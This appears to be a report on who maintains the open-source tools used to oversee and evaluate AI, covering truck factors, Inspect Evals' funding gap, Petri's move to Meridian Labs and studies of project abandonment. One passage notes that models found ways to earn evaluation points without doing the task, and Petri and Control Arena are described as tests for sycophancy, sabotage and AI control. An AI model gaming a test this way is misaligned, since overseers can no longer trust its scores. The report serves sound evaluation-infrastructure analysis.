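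Jabrayilzade and colleagues tried to correct for this with a formula that counts reviews and meetings and assumes all knowledge fades, halving in about five months. They tested it on 13 projects at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, against the engineers' own estimates. It was off by 5.46 people on average, compared with 5.80 for the method of Avelino and colleagues. With only 14 respondents, such a small improvement could easily be chance. In seven of the eight projects where engineers had listed their key colleagues, both methods gave the same names, mainly because review data were scarce. The methods found only 39% of the people on the engineers' lists. In two of the 13 projects, the older method also picked out a key developer who had not committed anything for more than a year and a half.

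Much of the work that sustains a project isn't coding. *Invisible Labor* (2025), an interview study of why long-term contributors leave open-source projects, emphasises communication and team building, and notes that founders often want to move on as a project matures. When a founder who settles disputes and recruits newcomers leaves, the truck factor may not change, but the project could lose the ability to replace the next person who leaves.

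Several other things can stop a tool even when plenty of people understand its code, including losing the ability to publish updates. A project may have ten capable developers but only one account that can release new versions under the name customers' computers check for updates. If the account's owner disappears, the other nine developers can write a fix but can't deliver it through the normal update. They would have to recover the account, or release the tool under another name and persuade every customer to switch.

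A tool also depends on whoever renews its domain name, pays its cloud bill and controls access to its database. For a hosted service, who does these jobs matters more than who wrote the code, because an expired payment card can take the service offline for everyone.

Funding can make a project safer or more fragile than its truck factor suggests. A developer of IPython, a tool for running Python interactively, told Avelino and colleagues that if the four people on their list left, the project would hire others, since all four were paid to do the work. The project can do this as long as the funding lasts. But if one grant or employer pays all four, the end of that funding could remove them all at once. An organisation may also stop maintaining a tool even though none of its developers have left, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective API.

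### Code that an AI wrote

The truck factor rests on the assumption that people understand the code they write. This was never entirely true, because developers forget old code and copy pieces they don't fully follow. Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that AI has now broken the link between authorship and understanding altogether. When an agent writes a module and a person approves it, the version history may credit that person however much of it they studied. The resulting truck factor still describes who approved the code, but Wheeler thinks it no longer measures who understands it.

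Cury and Avelino investigated how much AI-written code could change truck factors. They found 1,672 cases on GitHub where a developer had linked to a ChatGPT conversation and used some code from it. On average, developers had copied 39% of the lines they added in these cases. The researchers then simulated the same copying in 24 well-known projects. They removed 39% of the added lines from each developer's credit in a random 10% of that person's files, then in 20%, and so on up to 50%. Of the 120 resulting truck factors, 86 were lower than the original, one was higher, and the rest were unchanged. The typical fall was two people. At the 50% level, for example, the truck factor of Microsoft's code editor VS Code fell from 18 to 16.

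In this simulation, Cury and Avelino assumed that developers learn less from copied code and calculated what would follow, so it doesn't show that anyone at Microsoft understands less than before. Their copying rate comes from conversations that developers shared between 2023 and 2024, when developers mostly pasted in snippets. When an agent writes a whole module, the gap between the code a person has committed and the code they have read is much larger.

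Wheeler would reject the correction. Subtracting AI-written lines or giving more weight to careful reviews still estimates understanding from the version history, which Wheeler argues no longer contains the necessary information. A developer may have studied a module without ever committing to it, or approved thousands of lines without reading them. This is a strong objection to trusting the estimate for a particular person. It is less convincing as a claim that commits now reveal nothing about understanding, since people who direct and check an agent's work every day presumably learn something about it. Wheeler doesn't measure how much the link between commits and understanding has weakened. The proposed test is whether truck factors still predict how well teams handle incidents when compared with a direct measure of understanding, but no direct measure yet exists for whole teams.

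Asking maintainers whether they stand behind their code may not settle the matter either. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) cites an experiment by Seo, Deldari and Mentis with 30 participants. The more an AI had contributed to the code, the less the participants felt it was theirs, but they remained about as willing to be accountable for it. A maintainer could therefore promise in good faith to support a filter and still be unable to repair it quickly.

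AI could also make departures less harmful by helping newcomers understand abandoned code. Neither Wheeler nor Cury and Avelino test this. Until someone does, the practical course is to check directly whether a second person can do the work.

### Checks that a user can run

The user of an open-source oversight tool can carry out most of these checks in a day or two:

1. Calculate the truck factor of the core code, without add-ons, using the program that Avelino and colleagues published. Look through the list of developers for duplicates first. Then repeat the calculation with only the past year's commits, to see whether the key people are still active.
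2. Find out who employs or funds each key developer. If they all depend on one company or grant, treat the project as having a single point of failure.
3. Look up which accounts can publish a release, and when anyone other than the usual person last did so.
4. Ask who can log in to the servers, renew the domain name and pay the bills. There should be at least two people, and the second should have tried it recently.
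5. Ask for a small repair from someone other than the main author, or have one of your own engineers attempt it. Wheeler suggests looking for people who can predict what the system will do with an unfamiliar input and find the place where a given change belongs. A working repair is better evidence than a confident explanation.
6. Repeat the first three checks for any dependency whose failure would stop the tool.

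Users of a hosted service usually cannot see its version history, so they have to ask the vendor these questions and may not be able to verify the answers.

Suppose the travel company checks its open-source gateway. The project's page lists 300 contributors, and the program returns a truck factor of 12, which drops to 3 if the company excludes the integrations that outside vendors wrote. Those three developers all work for the same start-up, and only one of them has ever published a release. The company should plan for both that person's resignation and the sale of the start-up, however many contributors the project has.

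## Who maintains the evaluation tools that AI safety institutes share

Like the gateway in the invented travel company example, the software that governments use to test advanced AI models depends on only a few people. Several countries have an AI safety institute to do this testing. The institutes share software with each other and with independent researchers, and much of it runs on Inspect, the evaluation framework that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released in May 2024.

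Inspect and Inspect Evals have different maintainers. Inspect is a program that runs tests and records the results, and Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for it, on subjects such as hacking, coding and scientific knowledge. Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had each been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left the versions without outside review. AISI therefore launched the shared collection in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and Canada's Vector Institute.

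### The funding gap of autumn 2025

Arcadia Impact had maintained Inspect Evals under contract to AISI since January 2025. By September the collection held more than 90 evaluations. Its users included AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, the research organisation RAND, and METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. That autumn Arcadia asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public.

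Arcadia had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff on the project and had asked AISI to fund 3. AISI funded 1.2, because its budget was tight and the new contract had to cover 20% VAT. Arcadia expected £53,000 for September to November. The extra $50,000 would bring this to about £90,000, enough to fund the equivalent of 3 full-time staff.

Arcadia aimed to respond to bug reports and proposed code changes within three days. It calculated that meeting this target more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering, excluding urgent requests and growth in demand. It expected to have fewer than 45 hours. Arcadia doesn't state the period, but these figures are probably weekly, since it lists its staff's hours by the week and 1.2 posts come to 48 hours in a 40-hour week.

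Few of these people worked on the project full time. The main senior engineer worked 20 to 30 hours a week. Three other engineers each worked 4 to 20 hours, alongside a job at a bank, an honours degree and contract work for Anthropic. A programme manager worked about 20 hours, and a full-time technical lead, formerly of AISI, was due to start in October. Without the money, Arcadia expected either to stop most code reviews and bug fixes or to cut the managers who coordinated them.

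This account comes from the applicants, who had a reason to make the shortage sound serious. Arcadia also collected the testimonials that accompanied the request, and some of them don't quite match it. One contributor praised reviews that usually came within 24 hours, but Arcadia told donors that users found slow responses a significant problem. Both could be true if they describe different months or different kinds of request. The cut from 1.5 posts to 1.2 is more convincing than the forecast of missed targets, because AISI knew the terms of its own contract and could have contradicted a false figure.

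### Tests that changed without anyone noticing

Arcadia asked users what was going wrong and got detailed replies from six people at AISI and two at CAISI. Some evaluations crashed because of errors in the code. Others finished but gave misleading scores, for example because a tool was badly configured or the model had found a way to earn points without doing the task. Users who didn't trust the code checked it themselves, so several organisations might repeat the same check.

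Updates to other people's software caused some of the worst problems. An evaluation may use one library to download its questions, another to run the model's code safely, and a third to process the answers. When Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of one of its libraries, some evaluations stopped working. Arcadia reported that such updates could also change how evaluations worked without anyone noticing.

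Institutes often run these tests to check that their systems are set up correctly before a testing exercise, or to make sense of a strange result, so a broken test doesn't necessarily corrupt the final assessment. But a mistake can spread when another institute copies the test. An AISI researcher told Arcadia that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, on the one in Inspect Evals. If that code contained a mistake that CAISI didn't catch, the British and American results would agree but both be wrong.

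A few months earlier, the maintainers had explained in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) how they looked for such mistakes. Contributors ran a leading model on each new evaluation, compared its score with the published one, and investigated any difference of more than 5%. Differences this large were fairly common, because researchers tend not to publish the exact settings they used. To save money, contributors often ran only a random subset of the questions, spending at most $100 or using 10–20% of the full set. Automated tests covered basic functions, but people had to repeat the manual checks whenever an evaluation changed.

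Testing on a small subset of questions makes a subtle change hard to detect. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50%, and the maintainer tests it on 100 questions and accepts any score within five percentage points of that. The score will fall outside that range about 27% of the time by chance. If an update has lowered the model's true accuracy to 45%, the evaluation will still pass about half the time.

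Asking the same questions before and after an update works better. Abbas and colleagues recommend a paired analysis for comparing two models, and the same method can compare two versions of an evaluation. For each question, the maintainer subtracts the old score from the new one to get a difference d. The standard error of the average difference over N questions is

SE = SD(d) / √N

where SD(d) is the standard deviation of those differences. Suppose that after an update, 10 of 100 answers change from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. The average falls by 8 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.4 points to one of 14.6, so the update probably did change something. Treating the two runs as unrelated would give a margin of about 14 points either way, and the maintainer couldn't rule out chance. The paired check needs no new questions, but someone must keep the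 old results, pay for the new run and look into the 12 answers that changed. A team that is 23 hours short of its minimum is likely to put this off.

### What happened after the request

Donors gave the full $50,000. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, gave $10,000, and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. The grants lasted only until December, when more money would be needed.

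The project survived under a different maintainer. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *inspect-evals 0.22.0*, released on 25 September 2026, Generality Labs, a London non-profit that builds tools for evaluating the risks of frontier AI, now maintains the collection. The release credits Arcadia only as a contributor to the project's founding. There appears to be no public account of when or why the work moved, how many of the same engineers are still involved, or who funds Generality Labs. The package's "author" field still names AISI, so someone who checked only that field could easily conclude that a government department maintained the software.

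Generality Labs is certainly maintaining the collection. The collection had reached version 0.30.0 by 23 November, and in those two months Generality Labs added support for the newer Python 3.14 and raised the minimum version of the Inspect framework from 0.3.261 to 0.3.285. An institute that wants the latest fixes to its tests therefore has to update Inspect as well, and ought to check again that its scores haven't changed.

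The rules for contributing have become much stricter. In 2024 Allaire invited anyone to submit evaluations, but by September 2026 the project accepted code only from contributors it had approved in advance. Under the policy in the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), others can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it, and the maintainers decide how serious it is. People who write a new evaluation can host it themselves and add a link to a public register.

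This should save a lot of time, since reviewing other people's code was a large and growing part of Arcadia's work. It also makes it harder for a stranger to slip in a harmful change. However, the register leaves evaluations with their authors, and Arcadia had presented the collection as an alternative to research code that authors tend to leave unmaintained. The rule may also make it harder to find the next maintainer. Arcadia's main senior engineer joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and became a paid contractor six months later. Newcomers can still ask for approval, but they can no longer earn it just by submitting a good fix.

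### How many people develop Inspect

The underlying framework has had more contributors, though two people did most of the work in its first year and a half. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, a page from a service that tracks open-source projects, recorded 1,613 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 155 accounts by about September 2025. Two of the accounts belong to JJ Allaire, who led the development team, and another belongs to an automated program that proposes dependency updates.

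| Who opened the pull requests | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| JJ Allaire (475 and 180 from two accounts) | 655 | 41% |
| The developer "dragonstyle" | 345 | 21% |
| The next most active person | 75 | 5% |
| Everyone else, including 33 from the automated program | 538 | 33% |

If Allaire's accounts were counted separately, the largest share would appear to be 29%. These figures don't give a truck factor, because they include pull requests that the project never adopted. They are also more than a year old. Still, losing both leading developers in 2025 would probably have slowed Inspect's development badly. The remaining contributors included several AISI staff who had each opened around 30 pull requests and presumably knew parts of the code well.

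Inspect had only two accounts registered as maintainers on PyPI, the site from which Python users download packages. Other people with the right permissions might also have been able to publish a release by starting the project's automated publishing process. PyPI recorded 1.94 million downloads of Inspect in a month, which is a lot for software with two main developers, though automated systems account for an unknown part of that.

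Some of the other work on Inspect came from people with no secure income. The software engineer Anthony Duong started with a two-month project, stayed for seven months, and got 56 pull requests accepted across four Inspect repositories, 28 of them in the framework itself. Hobbhahn provided two grants of $10,000. Duong reported working the last five months unpaid while looking for longer-term funding, and asked for a third grant. Duong's additions include support for Google's Gemini agents and a way to correct scores after a run. Other developers have since built on this work, for example by adding a way to run tests written for another framework, so users may depend on Duong's code without knowing who wrote it.

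### Petri's move to Meridian Labs

The developers who built on Duong's work were at Meridian Labs, a non-profit that makes AI evaluation tools. In May 2026 it also took over Petri, which Anthropic had released as open source in October 2025. Petri tests how a model behaves in long, invented situations. One model, the auditor, reads a short description of a scenario, then plays the user and simulates any tools the tested model calls. It can rewind the conversation and try another approach. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on qualities such as flattery or dangerous behaviour, citing the messages that justify each score.

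Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic's control of Petri was a problem because others might use the test to compare Anthropic's models with its rivals'. Anthropic said the transfer would keep Petri independent of any AI lab, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral.

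The move helps with this, because Anthropic can no longer decide alone which scenarios come with Petri or how the judge should score them. But Petri still contains much of Anthropic's work, including scenarios from its *Petri 2.0* (2026), which added 70 in January. The examples in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* also use Claude models as auditor and judge to test an OpenAI model. Users can choose other models, but anyone who copies those settings will be using Anthropic's model to grade a competitor's.

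The transfer's effect on Petri's staffing and funding is much less clear. Anthropic's announcement covers neither, and Meridian Labs doesn't appear to have published a list of its funders. Anthropic compared the move to its donation to the Linux Foundation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. But the Linux Foundation collects fees from many corporate members, and there is no public sign that Meridian Labs has anything similar.

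Petri did gain some people who know the code. Meridian Labs now develops it with AISI's Red Team, which tests models by attacking them, and developers elsewhere have built an extension for testing several agents at once, described in *A Multi-Agent Extension for Petri*. Anthropic has a strong reason to help if the work falters, because its assessments have relied on Petri. A wealthy company might have lost interest in Petri, as Google's Jigsaw did with Perspective API. Meridian Labs is unlikely to, because it is a non-profit devoted to evaluation, but it could run out of money.

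The transfer also coincided with a large rewrite. Version 3.0 separates the auditor from the model under test so that users can adapt each one. Meridian Labs warns that this change breaks some programs written for version 2.0. People who aren't ready to switch can still use version 2.0, but it will stay useful only while somebody keeps it working with new models.

### Other shared tools

Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are responsible for many of the tools that work with Inspect. AISI publishes a list of these extensions and the organisation responsible for each. The table compares six tools connected with Inspect and one shared data format.

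Meridian Labs' *inspect-swe 0.3.2* (2026), a package for testing coding agents, has the clearest release date of these tools, 19 November. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes another tool, released by Anthropic's researchers, that measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour. The clearest funding figures come from *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, an appeal by the research non-profit Transluce, and from the charity Founders Pledge, which supports the EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members working on evaluation.

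| Tool | What it does | Maintainer or owner | Funding and releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect SWE | Runs coding agents inside Inspect | Meridian Labs | Funder unclear; version 0.3.2 in November 2026 |
| Inspect Scout | Analyses records of agents' behaviour | Meridian Labs | Funder unclear |
| Inspect Cyber | Helps researchers write hacking tests | AISI | UK public budget |
| Control Arena | Runs experiments on controlling and monitoring AI | AISI | UK public budget |
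| Docent | Summarises and searches records of agents' behaviour | Transluce | Donations; Transluce sought $11 million in a year for all its work |
| Bloom | Measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour | Released by Anthropic | First released December 2025; part of Petri since May 2026 |
| EvalEval data format | Records test results so that others can compare them | EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 from Founders Pledge for a related dashboard |

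Public listings rarely show how many people at an organisation work on a tool. A grant may not pay for upkeep, either. CAISI has adopted EvalEval's format, but the $63,000 is for a new public dashboard that uses it. If the format needs repairs in two years, the coalition may have to find other money.

Meridian Labs maintains at least five packages in the Inspect family besides Petri, so a funding crisis there could affect all of them at once. The boundary between Meridian Labs and AISI is also hard to see from outside. Anthropic describes Inspect itself as one of Meridian's tools in its announcement, while a 2026 job advertisement from METR links to Inspect's code in a UK government repository. An institute that relies on Inspect would want to know which of the two organizations pays the people who repair it.

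### What Apollo gained by giving up its own framework

Apollo Research gave up its own evaluation framework for Inspect, although relying on so few people might lead an evaluator to prefer its own. By early 2025, after trying Inspect for three months, Apollo had decided to build all its new evaluations there, for reasons it explained in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*.

Apollo had used its own framework for about a year, and it worked, but sharing a test with a partner meant rewriting it for the partner's software. Every group was also solving the same problems, such as how to let an agent run code without endangering the computer. Inspect already had features that Apollo's framework lacked, including web browsing and a mode in which someone must approve an agent's actions, and Apollo expected it to gain others that would have taken months to build. The Inspect team often answered complicated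 questions within hours and sometimes added a feature by the morning after Apollo asked for it.

Switching to Inspect also meant that Apollo lost the final say over design. Its own code, for example, was stricter about checking that each function received the right kind of data. Apollo expected to spend weeks moving its old evaluations and worried that an outside team would put other users' needs first. The trial changed its mind by convincing it that Inspect's developers were very capable and would maintain the software "for at least a few years".

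That confidence was reasonable, but it depended on a particular team. A small group that knows all of the code can add a feature overnight, but it is also hard to replace if it leaves. Apollo has some protection, since Inspect is open source and Apollo, which once wrote its own framework, could probably maintain a copy for a while. METR has gone further by advertising for an engineer to run its Inspect installation and the software METR has built around it.

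Sharing a framework can make institutes safer if they also pool the engineers who maintain it, as an invented example shows. Suppose five institutes each have their own framework, maintained by one engineer. Each year, each engineer has a 20% chance of leaving and each institute's budget for the work has a 5% chance of being cut. Each institute then has a 24% chance of losing its maintainer, so on average 1.2 of the five lose theirs each year. If they share one framework and pool all five engineers under one budget, the chance of losing everyone is about 5%, nearly all of it from the budget. The average number of institutes left without a maintainer falls to 0.25 a year, although all five would be affected together.

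If the institutes share the framework but pay for only one engineer, the chance of losing the maintainer goes back to 24%. The average number of institutes that lose their maintainer is 1.2, the same as without sharing, but now all five lose theirs in the same year. The institutes save four salaries but are no safer. In autumn 2025, Inspect Evals had four well-known organisations among its users and a contract for 1.2 posts, which put it much closer to this case than to the one with five engineers.

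## What happens when open-source maintainers stop

Inspect Evals had a new maintainer within about a year of its funding gap. Most open-source projects whose core developers leave fare worse, judging by several large studies of ordinary software such as web frameworks and JavaScript packages. These studies did not examine AI oversight tools separately, so their figures are only a substitute for the missing evidence on those tools.

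### How often a project finds a successor

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,932 popular GitHub projects to see what happens when all the core developers leave. Core developers here are the people counted in a project's truck factor. The researchers began with the 500 most popular projects in each of six programming languages, then dropped those with incomplete histories, less than two years of development or no real software. They also dropped projects that described themselves as unmaintained, so the sample leaves out some of the clearest failures.

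Of these projects, 57% had a truck factor of 1 and another 25% had a truck factor of 2. In 315 projects (16%), every core developer left at some point. Of those, 128 (41%) survived, meaning they attracted at least one new core developer. In 86% of the surviving projects, one new developer was enough for the project to survive, so many of them immediately depended on a single person again.

A developer counted as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. For example, the two core developers of Satis, a tool for PHP programmers, made their last commits in August and December 2015, so the project lost its last core developer in December. By January 2017 somebody else had written enough of the code to count as a core developer, and the project had recovered.

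To choose the one-year limit, the researchers looked at the gaps between each core developer's commits. Anyone who came back after a gap had not really left, so a good limit should be longer than most gaps. Only 38% of the developers never took a break longer than three months before returning, compared with 82% for one year and 95% for two. One year gave the best balance between wrongly counting developers as gone and waiting too long to count them. But because 18% of the developers had returned after more than a year away, a few of those counted as gone may have come back after the study ended.

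A new core developer arrived within a year in 64% of the rescued projects, or only about 26% of all the projects that lost their core developers. Users may have got help a little sooner than this suggests, because a newcomer can fix urgent bugs long before writing enough code to count as a core developer.

A bigger team didn't always protect a project. The Point Cloud Library, which processes 3D scans, had more than 2,000 files and a truck factor of 6, and all six developers had left by June 2015. Contributions then dropped sharply. A non-profit had supported the library financially, but its website and social media accounts hadn't been updated since 2014.

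Avelino and colleagues also emailed the people who had rescued projects, and 33 replied. Seventeen had stepped in because they used the software themselves, eleven because they wanted to contribute to open source, and five because they wanted to stop the project from dying. Only about one in eight was paid for the work. Twelve said that friendly and active owners or members had helped.

The most common barrier was lack of time, which seven people mentioned. Five had trouble getting permission to change the main repository. Anyone may repair a copy of open-source code, but an owner who has disappeared can't authorise anybody to change the original. The survey probably understates how serious this barrier is, because the researchers wrote only to people who had succeeded. Someone who offered to take over, got no answer and gave up would not have received the email.

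Owners have good reason to be careful about granting access, though, since someone could offer to take over a package in order to add malicious code. A tired maintainer with only one volunteer may have no good way to tell whether that person can be trusted.

### Is the loss of core developers a myth?

*Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the 2019 study on 36,464 projects, using the same truck factor program. It included much smaller projects, requiring only 20 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"), ten contributors and two years of development. In 32,689 projects (about 90%), all the core developers had left at least once. Only 27% of those projects recovered, nearly always through one new developer. These results contradict the paper's full title, which calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue.

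| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all core developers | 16% | 90% |
| Recovered, among those that did | 41% | 27% |
| Lost them and did not recover, among all projects | 10% | 65% |

Nourry and colleagues show that losing the whole core team is normal for a small project. But the paper does not support its title, because most of the projects did not recover and the study did not measure whether users were harmed when projects died.

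The gap between 16% and 90% is still surprisingly large. Popular projects presumably find it easier to keep and replace people, and the later study gave projects more years in which to lose them. The two papers also describe slightly different rules for deciding who has gone. Avelino and colleagues compared a developer's last commit with the project's latest commit. If a sole developer stopped and nobody committed anything afterwards, those would be the same commit, and the project would not count as having lost anyone. Nourry and colleagues describe counting a developer as gone after any year without a commit, so a project where all commits stopped would count both as losing its developers and as failing to recover. This difference could explain part of the gap in both loss and recovery rates, so the figures don't establish that small projects are five or six times as likely to lose their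 core developers.

The studies disagree about whether older projects are more likely to survive. Among the popular projects, those that recovered were younger than those that did not, with a median age of three years against four, and had slightly fewer developers. Among the smaller projects, the survivors were older and had more contributors. Perhaps age matters among the smaller projects because it separates those that found users from those that never did, whereas nearly all the popular projects already had users. Neither paper tests this. An oversight tool's age alone is weak evidence that it will survive.

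### What users do when a package dies

An abandoned project is a bigger problem because most of its users don't promptly switch to something else. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues studied 28,100 JavaScript packages that were downloaded at least 10,000 times in at least one month between 2015 and 2020. They counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers said so, for example by archiving the repository, or if at least two years of regular activity were followed by two years of none. By this definition, which misses packages whose activity declined gradually, maintainers abandoned 4,108 packages, or 15%. The abandoned packages had about as many downloads and stars as the rest, so users couldn't have predicted abandonment from a package's popularity.

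The researchers estimate that 283,000 projects on GitHub directly used one of these packages when its maintainer stopped. Of those, about 78,000 were still active. In a sample of 2,288 active projects, 419 had removed the abandoned package by September 2023. Miller and colleagues compared this with how projects respond to new versions, leaving out projects set to install them automatically.

| What happened to the package | Projects that responded | Average delay among those that did |
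|---|---|---|
| Its maintainer abandoned it | 18% | 13.5 months |
| It released an ordinary update | 17% | 10.5 months |
| It released a security patch | 44% | 8.5 months |

Some of the 82% that kept the package probably made a reasonable choice. Many of the projects were personal websites or hobby programs, and a package that formats dates can work for years without attention. Miller says in Sustain's *Courtney Miller on Maintainer Burnout and Software Abandonment* (2026), a podcast interview, that abandonment is not always bad. The study had no access to companies' private code, so it does not show whether businesses react faster. Within the sample, projects with commits from company email addresses were not clearly more likely to remove the package, nor were projects with more maintainers. Projects with basic documents, such as a licence and rules for contributors, were more likely to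 remove it.

At any given time, users were 1.58 times as likely to remove a package whose maintainer had announced that maintenance was ending as one whose maintainer had stopped without notice (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). This comparison is observational, and maintainers who write a notice may also be the ones who recommend a replacement. But writing a notice takes a departing maintainer only a few minutes, so even a much smaller effect would justify it.

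Users often don't know what to switch to. Developers interviewed for *We Feel Like We're Winging It* (2023) commonly tried more than one way of coping with an abandoned dependency. *Where to Go Now?* (2023) describes a program, built by Mujahid, Costa and colleagues, that suggests replacements based on what other projects switched to. When they showed its suggestions to 52 JavaScript developers, 54% learned of alternatives they hadn't known about.

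Miller and colleagues conclude, contrary to most writing on the subject, that helping projects move off an abandoned package might take less effort than keeping the package alive indefinitely. The average abandoned package had only about 19 active projects using it directly, and helping those projects move would also protect everyone further down the chain who depends on them. This makes sense where a good replacement exists, but it is much less attractive where each project would have to write its own.

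Users would have more time to respond if they could predict abandonment. In *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem*, Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs of it in 403,048 Java libraries, but did not study how users respond. About half of the libraries, many of them obscure, had published nothing in the last two years of the data. In each year from 2015 to 2021, between 21% and 24% of the active libraries made their final release.

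A slowdown in releases was a weak sign that a library would be abandoned. The most common pattern among abandoned libraries was a burst of releases, then a slower period, then a long silence before one last release. Based on the paper's counts, 59% of the libraries with this pattern were abandoned, compared with about 41% of all libraries with enough releases to classify. Among the abandoned libraries, 21% had averaged more than two releases a month over their lifetimes. A customer who watches only release dates will suspect some tools that are still maintained and miss some that are being abandoned.

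### Whether money keeps a project alive

OpenSSL, a library that a large share of the world's websites use to encrypt internet traffic, is the best-known case of money reaching a neglected project. On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers steal private keys and passwords from servers. Walden (2020) reports in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* that the project then had no full-time developers, about $2,000 a year in donations and almost 1,500 unresolved issues.

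Within weeks of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up a fund for critical open-source software, the Core Infrastructure Initiative. According to OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed has anything changed*, 19 companies promised it almost $4 million. The fund paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit, and donations paid for two more developers. The team spent about ten months recruiting, planning and writing policies before the big changes to the code began in February 2015. By the end of 2016 the number of commits per month had tripled.

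The project also reported 110 security holes in the five years after Heartbleed, compared with 66 in the previous sixteen years. Walden attributes the increase to people starting to look for them. Similarly, an AI filter or monitor may have no known faults only because nobody has the time to check.

Walden had no similar project to compare OpenSSL with, and Heartbleed brought publicity and volunteers as well as money. Some of the growth also started before Heartbleed became public, with contributors rising from 7 in 2012 to 33 in 2013, according to OpenSSL's own development figures. The number reached 127 in 2014.

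The period after the money ran out is perhaps more encouraging. An OpenSSL developer later told SecurityWeek that nearly all of the initial funding had ended. Commits fell from 4,857 in 2016 to 2,468 in 2019, but that was still twice the number in 2013. The project has since found other support, and people working for companies made three quarters of its commits in 2026. By November of that year it had recorded 5,897 commits, more than in any earlier year. However, only four of its 219 contributors had each made more than 5% of them, compared with three in 2013. Twelve years of attention made OpenSSL far more active and added many occasional contributors, but a handful of people still do much of the work.

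*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) gives better evidence of what money does in general than a single rescue can, because it compares projects that received public money with projects that did not. The money came from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for maintenance of important open-source software through contracts that start at €50,000 and last 6 to 24 months. Domenech Burin, who works for the agency, studied 12 code repositories from four projects it had funded: the Python Package Index, Ruby's package system, the Fortran language and the data transfer tool curl. The study used 62 similar repositories without this funding to estimate how active the 12 would have been without the money.

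| Activity | Estimated effect of funding | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| New issues | +249% | Yes |
| Accepted code changes | +175% | Yes |
| Commits | +144% | Yes |
| Proposed code changes | +138% | Yes |
| Closed issues | +127% | No |
| Contributors | +3% | No |
| Releases | −48% | No |

The increase in commits is unsurprising, because the agency was paying people to write code. The results for closed issues and releases are not significant, but they are too uncertain to rule out an effect. The estimated effect on the number of contributors, however, is close to zero, so there is no sign that the money gave these projects more people to fall back on. Domenech Burin suggests that money alone may not fix a shortage of maintainers, and notes that the agency runs separate programmes for the people behind the code.

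The study covers only four projects, all famous and still active, so it can't show whether funding prevents abandonment. A better comparison would be with projects that nearly won a contract but missed out for lack of money. Domenech Burin considered this comparison but could not make it because those projects had not agreed to the use of their data.

The type of funding seems to matter too. Maintainers interviewed for *Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure* (2024) thought that a job, or a business built on the project, was the most sustainable support, though hard to get. They described sponsorship from individuals and companies as "pocket money". Grants are larger but they end, and *Invisible Labor* points out that someone then has to spend time applying for the next one. Arcadia Impact's appeal in autumn 2025, which kept Inspect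 Evals going for only a few months, is a typical example.

A funder also has to decide which projects to support. In *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026) modelled how better or worse maintenance of one Python package would affect all the others that rely on it. About 700 of the 718,750 packages they covered, or 0.1%, accounted for roughly 80% of the modelled impact. That is few enough for a consortium of governments and companies to look after.

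This approach would probably miss most oversight tools because it gives high scores to packages that many other packages depend on. Few packages usually depend on a finished filter or a collection of evaluations, so it would score low even if every AI safety institute used it. Funding the top 700 packages would make the libraries that oversight tools depend on safer, but someone else would have to pay for the tools themselves.

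### What AI changes for maintainers

These studies of abandonment all cover a period when people did most of the maintenance. Miller and colleagues stopped observing projects in September 2023, and Hasan and colleagues' data end a year later. AI agents can now write many of the repairs that maintainers used to write by hand, which could make projects easier to rescue and abandoned packages easier to replace.

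The barriers that successors described to Avelino and colleagues give some idea of how much agents could help. An agent could save a new maintainer time, work through a backlog of issues and check that a repair doesn't break older programs. Those three problems came up 14 times in the survey. But an agent can't give the new maintainer permission to change the original repository. For users, an agent could replace an abandoned package in an afternoon, including changing every place in the code that calls it. The 18% removal rate may therefore be too pessimistic for 2026. But many projects had not even installed security patches, which usually takes much less work than replacing a package, so effort can't be the only obstacle.

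AI also makes it easy to send maintainers more work. Domenech Burin warns that AI-generated noise in issue trackers makes the number of new issues harder to interpret. Some of the 249% increase at the funded projects could be such noise, since well-known projects like curl are obvious targets.

When OpenSSL received more contributions from people without a company affiliation, company employees did most of the extra reviewing. The number of unaffiliated contributors rose from 90 in 2025 to 141 in the first eleven months of 2026, and they changed two and a half times as much code. The total number of reviews rose by 30%, but unaffiliated contributors did only 3% of them, and people working for companies did the rest. OpenSSL doesn't record who used AI, so the rise in contributions may have other causes. OpenSSL also has paid staff to handle the extra work, unlike a project run by two volunteers.

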